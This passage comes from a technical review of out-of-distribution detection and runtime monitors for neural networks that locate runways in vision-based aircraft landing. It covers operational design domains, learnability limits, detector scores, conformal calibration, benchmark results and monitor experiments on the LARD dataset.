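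Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by increasing the brightness of images. Their classifier got 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images right, but its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. These figures don't show where the images become OOD. A company could call a set of images OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition is unambiguous, but it depends on a whole set of images and a particular network, so a monitor could not apply it to a single image during a landing.

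### Changed appearance and new content

Hodge and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x), the distribution of labels for a given input, stays the same. Its causes include weather, nightfall, and faults inside the system, such as a loose camera mounting that vibrates or a software module that supplies a temperature in the wrong unit. Sometimes the training data were unbalanced from the start because certain situations were too dangerous or expensive to record.

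In a semantic shift, the content of the input is new. The standard example is a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. Dario and colleagues also include new attributes of known objects and unusual interactions between objects. A closed runway with a large cross painted on it would be an example for a network trained only on open runways.

The two kinds of shift call for different responses because a network can still give the right answer after a covariate shift, and a good network often will. A classifier that receives a new class cannot be right, because that class is not among its outputs. The two kinds also overlap at the extremes. Light fog is a covariate shift, but when fog is thick enough to hide the runway, the image no longer contains the information needed to find the runway's corners.

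Researchers also distinguish "far" OOD inputs, which look nothing like the training data, from "near" ones, which resemble it. Near OOD inputs are harder to detect and probably more relevant to aviation, since a landing camera is much more likely to capture a runway-like taxiway than a cat.

### Three boundaries that do not coincide

The ODD is easy to confuse with two other sets of inputs. The in-distribution set contains inputs like the training data. The model scope contains the inputs on which a particular network gives an acceptable answer, so it changes whenever someone retrains the network. The table gives examples of inputs that belong to some of these sets but not others. Its first three traffic-sign examples come from Hodge and colleagues.

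| Region | Traffic signs | Runways |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | A Chinese sign, for a car designed for Europe | An approach with the aircraft banked at 20 degrees |
| Inside the ODD but absent or nearly absent from the data | A rare sign found in very few training images | A permitted runway in desert, if every training runway had grass around it |
| Familiar but misjudged | A sign in the training data that the network failed to learn | An ordinary clear view in which the network puts the runway in the wrong place |
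| Unfamiliar but handled correctly | A faded sign that the network still recognises | An unusually bright image in which the network still finds the runway |

Terminology also varies for familiar inputs that the model misjudges. Hodge and colleagues count them as OOD with respect to the model, while Dario and colleagues call them in-distribution errors. Under the first usage, a company that says its monitor targets all OOD inputs could mean that it targets every error.

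Dario and colleagues draw the ODD as the largest set, with the training distribution inside it. They say they chose this arrangement because safety authorities advise specifying the ODD first and then collecting training data that represent it. Their own dataset fit this arrangement only after they removed more than a third of the data.

### From an ODD to requirements on data

That dataset was LARD, a public collection of runway images for developing vision-based landing systems. Its training images are synthetic views made with Google Earth Studio. Building on work by Cappi and colleagues, Dario and colleagues wrote an ODD with four conditions:

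- The runway has distinctive markings, such as a centre line.
- The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway.
- The whole runway is visible in the image.
- It is clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other adverse weather.

The approach cone makes the second condition checkable by giving ranges for six measurable quantities:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
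| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

These ranges describe the aircraft, but the network receives only pixels. Cappi and colleagues therefore used the camera's geometry to work out what the ranges imply for the image, and listed the visible features a person would use to find a runway. They then checked whether the LARD images were relevant to the ODD and represented it well.

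Dario and colleagues compared each training image's recorded position and attitude with the cone and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 images (64%) were inside it. They trained and validated their network on these alone. The cone is fairly narrow, since it excludes the 10 to 15 degrees of roll that Theau and Ducoffe associated with heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres.

The 64% figure covers only the cone. LARD's records contain no information on weather or lighting, so the researchers could not check the fourth condition in the same way. When they later added artificial fog to test images, the foggy images were outside the ODD as written. But their recorded positions had not changed, so the ODD monitor accepted them, and the researchers treated them as cases for the OOD monitor. In practice, a system's onboard sensors determine which ODD violations it can detect.

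The number of images can also overstate the variety in a dataset. The 6,410 training images show just 22 runways. Dario and colleagues kept all images of the same runway together when they set aside validation data, because these images are so alike that a random split would have leaked information. The number of runways is a better guide than the number of images to whether a new airport will be familiar to the network.

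### Whether anyone can learn to detect the unfamiliar

Engineers can write the ODD down, but a detector must learn the boundary of the training distribution from examples. Fang and colleagues, extending a 2022 conference paper, studied when this is possible. They call detection learnable if a single method approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions D_in and D_out under consideration.

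Their first impossibility result assumes that the learner never sees D_out and that the two distributions may overlap. A detector can avoid rejecting familiar inputs by accepting everything, or avoid missing unfamiliar ones by rejecting everything, but it cannot avoid both errors if some images can come from either distribution. The best compromise depends on D_out and π, and the training data contain no information about either.

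Their second result is that detection is not learnable in general even without overlap. It assumes that the set of possible detectors has limited capacity, which is normally true of neural networks, that for any given input some detector in the set could flag it, and that there is no limit on how many different inputs the detectors can accept. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that the result holds without any limit on capacity, even if the number of examples needed may differ from one distribution to another. However many training inputs the learner has, infinitely many pairs of distributions would fit them.

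Fang and colleagues prove that, for common types of network, out-of-distribution detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite, assuming that in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap. The number of possible digital images is finite, but it is so large that the guarantee has no practical value for a landing camera.

Both groups also found assumptions that make detection possible:

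| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| They do not overlap | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and one of the densities changes only gradually | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar ones have a density and fill a convex region | Yes, but nobody can fix a sufficient sample size in advance |

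With a gap of τ, the method accepts an input if it lies within τ of some training input and rejects it otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

The assumption of a gap fails badly if engineers measure distance in pixels. Camera noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 puts two photographs taken from exactly the same spot about 2.2 apart in ℓ2, so the detector would accept the second photograph only if τ were larger than that. But a vehicle on the runway that covers three by three pixels and changes each of their colour values by 0.3 moves the image by only 1.6, so the detector would accept that image too. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that there may be a gap in the internal features of a suitably trained network, which would explain why detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks. Someone would have to show that this gap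 exists for each application. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Unfamiliar images with a higher likelihood

A generative model, which learns a distribution well enough to produce new examples, can estimate the density directly. A detector could then reject images that the model gives a low density, or likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found, contrary to their expectations, that models sometimes gave higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution images than to images from the training distribution.

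"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" describes a test of Glow, a generative model, after training on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles. The model assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 test images 3.464, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that difference corresponds to a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

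Part of the explanation is that, in many dimensions, the region of highest density can hold very little probability. For 3,072 independent values from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where all of them are zero, but almost every sample lies about 55 units from that point. A detector that relies on density would therefore rate the all-zero input as the least suspicious of all. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is close to the average for familiar inputs, so that an unusually high value also counts as suspicious. The results varied drastically between generative models on the same pairs of datasets.

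*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reproduced the failure with a simple Gaussian model, so it isn't limited to deep networks. Newer detectors use other quantities from a generative model, such as the slope and curvature of the log-density in Barkley and Culbertson's *SCOPED* (2025). Fog removes detail from an image, so the danger for a landing camera is that a likelihood detector might rate a foggy image as more normal than a clear one.

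### Why a perfect density is not enough

One could blame these results on inaccurate models. Le Lan and Dinh ruled this out by assuming that the density is known exactly. They start from the idea that an image file is just one way of recording a scene. Converting it to another format loses nothing if the conversion can be reversed, so whether the scene is anomalous should not depend on the format. But the density does depend on it. If z = f(x) is the converted input, then

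p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det J_f(x)|

where the determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Density falls where f spreads inputs apart and rises where it pushes them together.

If the average brightness b of runway images is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere in that range. Storing b² instead changes the density to 1/(2b), which is 5 for a dark image with b = 0.1 and 0.5 for the brightest. A detector that rejects images with density below 0.6 would accept every image when using b, but reject the brightest sixth of the same images when using b².

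Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable conversion can produce almost any pattern of densities, including one that reverses the original ranking. Another conversion can swap the densities of a normal and an anomalous input while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. These conversions also defeat the typicality test.

Even though a landing camera has a single fixed format, the company has to justify its choice of format or features, because the choice affects which images the monitor rejects. The argument does not prove that detection is impossible.

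A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, since a conversion changes both densities in the same way. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use Bayes' rule to show that the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x). In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centered on 0, and unfamiliar inputs follow the same distribution centered on 2. The inputs −2 and 2 have equal density under the familiar distribution. But if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, 2 is about seven times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar.

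To compute the ratio, someone must specify what unfamiliar inputs look like. Li and colleagues tested a related approach by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Similarly, a detector trained with fog, snow and lens dirt as examples of unfamiliar inputs might still fail on a hazard that resembles none of them.

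### Whether to look for unfamiliar inputs or for errors

Guérin and colleagues think OOD detection is the wrong goal. A monitor is meant to stop wrong outputs, so they want researchers to judge it by how well it recognises inputs outside the model scope. To test how much difference this makes, they simulated a perfect OOD detector using the known origin of every image. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones and used two types of network.

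When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests. It did worse on images with a changed appearance and on adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. The ranking of real monitors changed when the researchers scored them on detecting the network's errors.

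The 7% is probably far too optimistic for a system in service, because it depends on how common new objects are. Suppose a network misclassifies 6.3% of familiar images, as theirs did on CIFAR-10, and every image of a new object. If half of all images show new objects, a perfect OOD detector misses about 6% of the errors. If only one in a hundred does, the detector misses about 86%, because most errors are then on familiar images.

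Li and colleagues object to the methods more than the goal. Most OOD detectors examine a network trained for another task and check whether its internal features are unusual or its prediction is uncertain. Neither check establishes whether the input came from a different distribution. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs, and a detector based on its features did barely better than chance on pictures of dogs. Detectors based on uncertainty can also make the opposite mistake, because a photograph of several objects can make the prediction uncertain even when the photograph comes from the same source as the training data.

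Dario and colleagues address both objections by separating two kinds of monitor, so that each can have its own test. They reserve the name "OOD monitor" for components that examine only the input and its metadata, and class anything that examines the network's features or outputs as a monitor of the model scope.

They also defend rejecting unfamiliar inputs as a precaution. The model scope is clear in a laboratory, where every image has a label, but in flight nobody knows the right answer. A monitor can then only look for signs of an error, and those signs come from the same network that the unfamiliar input may have disrupted. In their tests on corrupted images, the OOD monitor generally caught far more errors than the model-scope monitor, though it also rejected many correct outputs. A certification authority has a further reason for caution, because the statistical evidence for the network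 covers only inputs like the test data. Even if the network performs well in snow, the company cannot count that performance toward certification until it has tested the network in snow.

This defence is convincing for semantic shifts, where the network may have no correct output, but weaker for changes of appearance. A landing aid that rejected every slightly hazy image would be unavailable when the pilot most needed it, and Li and colleagues argue that users often want a network to cope with such changes instead of flagging them. Training for detection can even make a network worse at coping with them. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about unfamiliar examples, its accuracy on images with changed appearance fell by more than 10%.

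For conditions that an aircraft will meet regularly, such as light haze, it seems better to collect images, retrain the network and test it on them, so that those conditions become in-distribution. Rejecting inputs is a better fit for conditions that nobody has tested. Even a perfect OOD monitor will accept in-distribution images that the network misjudges, so the safety case also needs a limit on how often these errors occur.

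## How detectors work and how often they fail

A detector turns each input into a single number, the score, and compares it with a threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, write the rule so that a high score means an unusual input:

reject x if S(x) ≥ λ

Engineers have to choose both the score S and the threshold λ. The score determines how well the detector can tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The threshold determines how many familiar inputs the detector rejects (false alarms) and how many unfamiliar ones it lets through (misses). Lowering λ reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

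### What the score measures

Most scores come from inside the network. The softmax function converts a classifier's class scores F_j(x) into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_j(x) = exp(F_j(x)) / Σₖ exp(F_k(x))

The simplest detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), treats the largest p_j as the network's confidence and uses S(x) = 1 − max p_j(x). It takes almost no extra computation, but it ignores the overall size of the class scores. A network that gives three classes 12, 4 and 3 has a confidence of 0.9995, and so does one that gives them 5, −3 and −4. The energy score keeps this information:

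S(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(F_j(x))

It is about −12 in the first case and −5 in the second, so it rates the second input as more unusual.

Other detectors look at the network's features, the values h(x) in a late layer from which it computes the class scores. The Mahalanobis score measures how far these are from the nearest class average:

S(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data, and the matrix Σ describes how features usually spread around those averages. The formula uses the inverse of Σ to measure distance relative to that spread. Suppose two features vary independently, one typically by 1 and the other by 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 then adds 0.25 to the score in the first feature and 25 in the second. The formula assumes that the features of every class follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread, which is often wrong.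 A "relative" version subtracts the same kind of distance measured from the training data as a whole.

A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't need that assumption. Its score is the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest feature vector in the training data. This resembles the rule that makes detection learnable when a gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but it measures distance between features instead of pixels. Storing the training features and searching them for every new image takes memory and time.

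Box abstraction takes less computation. During training, engineers record the lowest and highest value that each neuron in a layer takes on inputs the network handles correctly. These ranges form a box, and the detector rejects any input whose neuron values fall outside it. A single box can include values unlike any that were recorded. If two neurons have only produced the pairs (1, 5), (2, 6), (8, 1) and (9, 2), one box around all four also contains (5, 3). Engineers therefore group similar values and draw a box around each group. With one box around the first two pairs and another around the last two, the detector rejects (5, 3).

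It is also possible to leave the network out and measure the image itself. Dario and colleagues use brightness, colour saturation, the number of edges and entropy, which describes how evenly an image uses the available grey levels:

H = −Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

where qᵢ is the share of pixels with grey level i. A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has 8. Fog should usually lower the entropy and sensor noise should raise it. But a truck parked on the runway would hardly change any of the four measurements.

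Researchers designed most of these scores for classifiers. A network that outputs the positions of runway corners has no class scores, so MSP and energy do not apply to it without adaptation. Dario and colleagues note that very few detectors exist so far for networks that locate objects in images.

### Choosing the threshold by conformal calibration

A detector's score has no natural scale, so an engineer cannot tell from an energy score of −5 whether to reject the image. Conformal calibration converts scores into false-alarm rates. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) describe the procedure and apply it to standard detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*.

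Engineers set aside n familiar inputs that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and compute their scores. For a new input x, the detector then calculates a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with a score of at least S(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector rejects x if p(x) is at most α, the false-alarm rate the engineers have chosen. With 999 calibration images and α = 1%, it rejects an image if at most nine calibration images have a score at least as high as that image's.

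If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it will be among the ten highest at most 1% of the time. This holds for any score and any network. But with n calibration images, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of one in a million would require at least 999,999 calibration images.

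The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, but they have only one. If no two scores tie, the true false-alarm rate for a given set follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 999 images and α = 1%, about one calibration set in twenty gives a true rate above 1.6%. Novello and colleagues checked the formula on more than 530,000 photographs of house numbers, split into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. The rates they measured closely matched the predicted distribution.

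They recommend a correction for certification. The company chooses a small probability δ that it will accept of its calibration set being misleading. If the set is not misleading, the corrected false-alarm rates are at least as high as the true ones at every threshold. With δ at 1%, the correction lowers the usual benchmark score by one or two percentage points, which seems reasonable.

Calibration does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses, because the calculation uses only familiar inputs and the ranking argument fails for an input from another distribution. A detector that ignored the image and generated a random score could still be calibrated to a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it would catch only 1% of unfamiliar images. The false-alarm guarantee also holds only while familiar inputs in service resemble the calibration set, so images from one week of clear weather at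 three airports would be a poor basis for a threshold at a fourth.

### Two ways to grade a detector

To estimate misses, researchers test the detector on images they regard as unfamiliar. They usually report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. If four familiar images score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones score 3.5 and 6, the unfamiliar image scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, and the AUROC is 87.5%.

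AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use in an aircraft. The false-positive rate at 95% (FPR@95) describes performance at one threshold, but researchers define it in two ways. The explanation of AUROC in *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, calls familiar inputs "positive", while Zhang and colleagues call unfamiliar ones positive. AUROC is the same either way, but FPR@95 is not:

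- With unfamiliar inputs as positive, FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.
- With familiar inputs as positive, it is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

The two definitions can give very different results. If scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for familiar inputs and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 for unfamiliar ones, FPR@95 is 90% by the first definition and 43% by the second. Anyone who reads "FPR@95" in a certification application should ask which definition the company used.

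### Results on the standard benchmarks

OpenOOD divides its unfamiliar images into "near" and "far" groups. For ImageNet, the near group consists of two collections of objects that are hard for detectors to distinguish from the 1,000 familiar classes. The far group consists of plants, textures and a varied set of photographs, which are easier to distinguish. The table gives AUROC results from Zhang and colleagues for two ordinary networks. ASH, a newer method, sets most of the smaller values in a late layer to zero before computing an energy score.

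| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 74.3% | 84.2% | 89.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 86.4% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 93.0% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 75.3% | 78.5% |

ASH is the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, so a company cannot pick a detector from its results on someone else's images. The ranking also depends on the network's design. ASH got much worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet network with a transformer, while the relative Mahalanobis score worked much better with transformers.

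Progress on near-OOD images has been slow for networks of moderate size. The best result in 2023 was 82.2%, from ASH with a network trained on artificially varied images. In *TINS*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report 82.7% for near images and 96.9% for far ones. Their FPR@95 is 13.0% for far images and 57.9% for near ones, so under either definition of that measure, the detector makes one kind of error on more than half of the near-OOD test.

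TINS relies on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches text. An image counts as familiar if it matches the names of the known classes better than a list of other words. As the system runs, it adds entries to that list based on images it has flagged as suspicious. This improves the results, but it also makes the detector's behaviour depend on the images it has already processed. On an easier benchmark, its FPR@95 rose from 6.7% to 9.6% when the unfamiliar datasets arrived one after another. EASA's proposed rules initially exclude learning during operation, so a detector like this would probably not be acceptable in an aircraft.

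Larger networks do better. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong image classifier with 305 million parameters. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that the best detector missed when it accepted 95% of familiar ones:

| Unfamiliar images | OpenOOD group | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | Far | 5.8% |
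| NINCO (objects, checked by hand) | Near | 16.9% |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard (similar objects) | Near | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | New | 65.0% |

Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of the 21 detectors separately for each dataset. This makes detectors look better than they would in use, because an engineer can't do the same for a hazard nobody has photographed. EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection from which SSB-hard takes its classes, so those objects may not have been new to it. However, some of the older datasets contain a few familiar objects by mistake, which makes detectors look worse than they are.

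The last row gives results for a new test made from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. One image labelled "electric ray", for example, shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. Annotators found 655 images that clearly belong to none of the 1,000 classes. In most other tests, the unfamiliar images come from a different source, so a detector may do well by using differences in how people collected or processed the pictures. Those differences are absent here. Every combination of network and detector in the study missed at least 51% of these images.

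Detection became much easier when the researchers specified which objects to expect. A model similar to CLIP missed only 6.0% when given the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the new test, but 51.3% when given names of similar objects that a language model had suggested. The model could evidently tell the objects apart, but only when given the right names. This method suits a company that knows which objects its landing camera might mistake for a runway, such as taxiways and straight roads, but it doesn't help with hazards that nobody has thought of.

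These benchmarks test whether detectors can flag new objects, and their images of known objects are all ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder version that added blurred, noisy and stylised pictures of known objects to the familiar images. AUROC on near images fell by more than ten points for most detectors, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for MSP. The detectors tended to flag a blurry picture of a dog as an unknown object. The same problem arises in medical imaging. A network that looks for dividing cells in tissue slides might be given a slide from another scanner, which shows familiar tissue with a changed appearance, or a slide of another type of tumour, which may show something new. A detector that cannot distinguish these cases would raise an alarm whenever a hospital replaced its scanner.

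### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Benchmarks often contain thousands of unfamiliar images, but an aircraft may meet very few. Let π be the share of frames that are OOD, t the share of those that the detector catches, and a its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

πt / (πt + (1 − π)a)

Suppose one frame in 1,000 is OOD, and the detector catches 95% of OOD frames while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, which is better than the near-OOD results above. Out of 1,000 frames, it raises 0.95 real alarms on average and about 50 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. At 30 frames a second, that averages one or two false alarms a second, although they would tend to come in bursts because successive frames look alike.

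For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one familiar frame in 1,050 while still catching 95% of OOD frames. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but cause more misses.

The detector in this example removes most of the unfamiliar frames. Among the frames it accepts, about one in 19,000 is OOD, compared with one in 1,000 before filtering. Whether this justifies 50 false alarms for each real one depends on how the system responds to an alarm. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the system skips the frame and uses the next one, but not if each alarm makes the pilot abandon the landing.

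### Three monitors on a landing camera

Dario and colleagues tested how monitors perform on the task itself. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small and fast object detector, to draw a box around the runway, then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or if the overlap between the predicted box and the true one was less than 70% of the area they covered together.

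Each image passed through three monitors in turn:

1. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the permitted approach cone.
2. The OOD monitor checked the four image statistics and rejected an image if any of them was more extreme than in nearly all of the training images.
3. The model-scope monitor used box abstraction on values from the network's last layer, with boxes drawn around values from correct detections.

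The study grades monitors by three measures, each a share of all images. The safety gain is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. The residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong but the monitor accepted, and the availability cost is the share that the network got right but the monitor rejected. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and is the share of rejected images that the network got wrong.

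| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD and model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
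| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

The three monitors together stopped nearly half of the errors, reducing the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105. Dario and colleagues point out that the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which means the monitors mostly catch different errors.

But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the residual hazard to 0.120, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. The network was wrong on 18% of the images they accepted, compared with 20% of images without a monitor. Only the model-scope monitor picked out errors much more often than random selection would.

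This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the conditions for which the company designed the system. It should reject an image outside those conditions even if the network is right about it, and the network was nearly as accurate outside the approach cone as inside it.

The OOD monitor rejected 19% of these unaltered images, which seems high. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example cutoff. If they cut off 1% at both ends of each of the four measurements, the monitor should have rejected no more than about 8% of images similar to the training images. Different scenery around the new runways may explain the rest. The training images covered only 22 runways, so thresholds based on them might not suit others.

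In a second experiment, the researchers altered every test image with fog, noise, blur and extra brightness at three strengths. The ODD monitor played no part, because the recorded positions had not changed. The table shows some of the results, again as shares of all images:

| Alteration | Errors with no monitor | OOD monitor: errors missed | OOD monitor: correct outputs rejected | Model-scope monitor: errors missed | Model-scope monitor: correct outputs rejected |
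|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fog | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Heavy Gaussian noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |

Under mild noise, the OOD monitor stopped every error but rejected 99.8% of the images, about two thirds of which the network would have gotten right. In heavy fog, the monitor rejected 95% of images, although the network found the runway correctly in 71%. A monitor that switched the system off whenever there was noise or fog would have done about as well.

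Medium frosted blur, which makes an image look as if the camera were behind frosted glass, nearly doubled the network's errors, but the OOD monitor rejected about the same share of images as before. The monitor missed 85% of the errors, apparently because the blur left brightness, saturation, entropy and edges within their usual ranges.

The model-scope monitor did badly in heavy noise, rejecting 46% of the images the network got right and only 6% of those it got wrong. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the values behind each box the network draws. If noise hides the runway and the network draws no box, the monitor may have nothing to examine. Because of such weaknesses, Dario and colleagues recommend using an OOD monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images.

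Dario and colleagues consider frequent rejection of corrupted images acceptable because such images are rare in practice. That rarity is plausible for images from a faulty sensor but less so for images taken in fog. The monitors were deliberately simple, and more sophisticated ones might do much better. Even so, the researchers conclude that the system is not available often enough for safety-critical applications.

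### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that ReLU networks usually become more confident as inputs get less like their training data.

The small network used earlier to illustrate proofs shows why. It computes

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2

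Suppose the network is a classifier whose two classes have scores s and 0, so that its confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For the input (1.0, 0.5), s is 0.8 and the confidence is 69%. Multiplying the input by ten gives (10, 5), where s is 9.8 and the confidence is 99.99%. The network is much more confident about the second input, even though that input could be far from anything in the training data.

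The same thing happens in large networks. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and its class scores are linear functions within each one. If an input keeps moving away from the origin in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the scores change at constant rates, and the gap between the leading class and the others keeps growing. The softmax confidence therefore approaches 100%, except in special cases, such as when two leading classes have scores that grow at exactly the same rate. More training on ordinary images can't prevent this, because the network's structure causes it for almost any weights.

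The energy score has the same weakness. In the example, it falls from about −1.2 to −9.8, which makes the distant input look more familiar. A score based on distances between features would detect the change, because the two neuron values rise from 1.5 and 0.5 to 15 and 5.

However, distances between features can fail because of feature collapse, in which a network gives very different inputs almost the same features. For both (0, 1) and (−5, 6), the two neurons in the small network have the values 1 and 0, so a detector that looks only at these neurons cannot tell the inputs apart. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes a test in which engineers leave out part of the training data, train the network on the rest and check that the missing part does not collapse. A related test leaves out certain combinations of conditions.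 For example, the training data might include snow at noon and grass at dusk, but not snow at dusk.

Each pixel value has a minimum and a maximum, so camera images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem doesn't prove that a landing network will be overconfident on any real image. Hein and colleagues proposed a training method for images that searches around noise images for the inputs on which the network is most confident and trains it to give low confidence on them. The method greatly reduced confidence on such inputs with little effect on ordinary accuracy, but it has no proven guarantee.

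### Detectors that come with a proof

A detector computes its score from the input, so an attacker who can alter the input can try to change the score. The attack can make an unfamiliar image look ordinary, or make an ordinary image look unfamiliar so that the system rejects it and becomes unavailable. Zhang and colleagues warn that adversarial attacks can easily defeat existing detectors, and that adding a detector gives an attacker one more component to target. High detection rates on ordinary test images don't show how well a detector would perform against these attacks.

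Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, responded with a detector whose output they can bound. They train a second, smaller network to estimate the probability that an input is familiar, written p_in(x), and combine it with an ordinary classifier for K classes:

confidence in class y = p_in(x) · p(y | x, familiar) + (1 − p_in(x)) / K

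If the input is certainly familiar, the combination equals the classifier's usual confidence. If it is certainly unfamiliar, every class gets the same probability, 1/K. The second term is the same for every class, so the combination never changes which class ranks first, and the classifier keeps its accuracy.

The confidence can never exceed p_in(x) + (1 − p_in(x))/K, however the large classifier behaves, so it is enough to prove a limit on the small network's output. Interval bound propagation can do this. Suppose there are ten classes, and the method proves that p_in stays below 0.1 for every small change to an unfamiliar image. Then no attack of that size can raise the combined confidence to 0.19.

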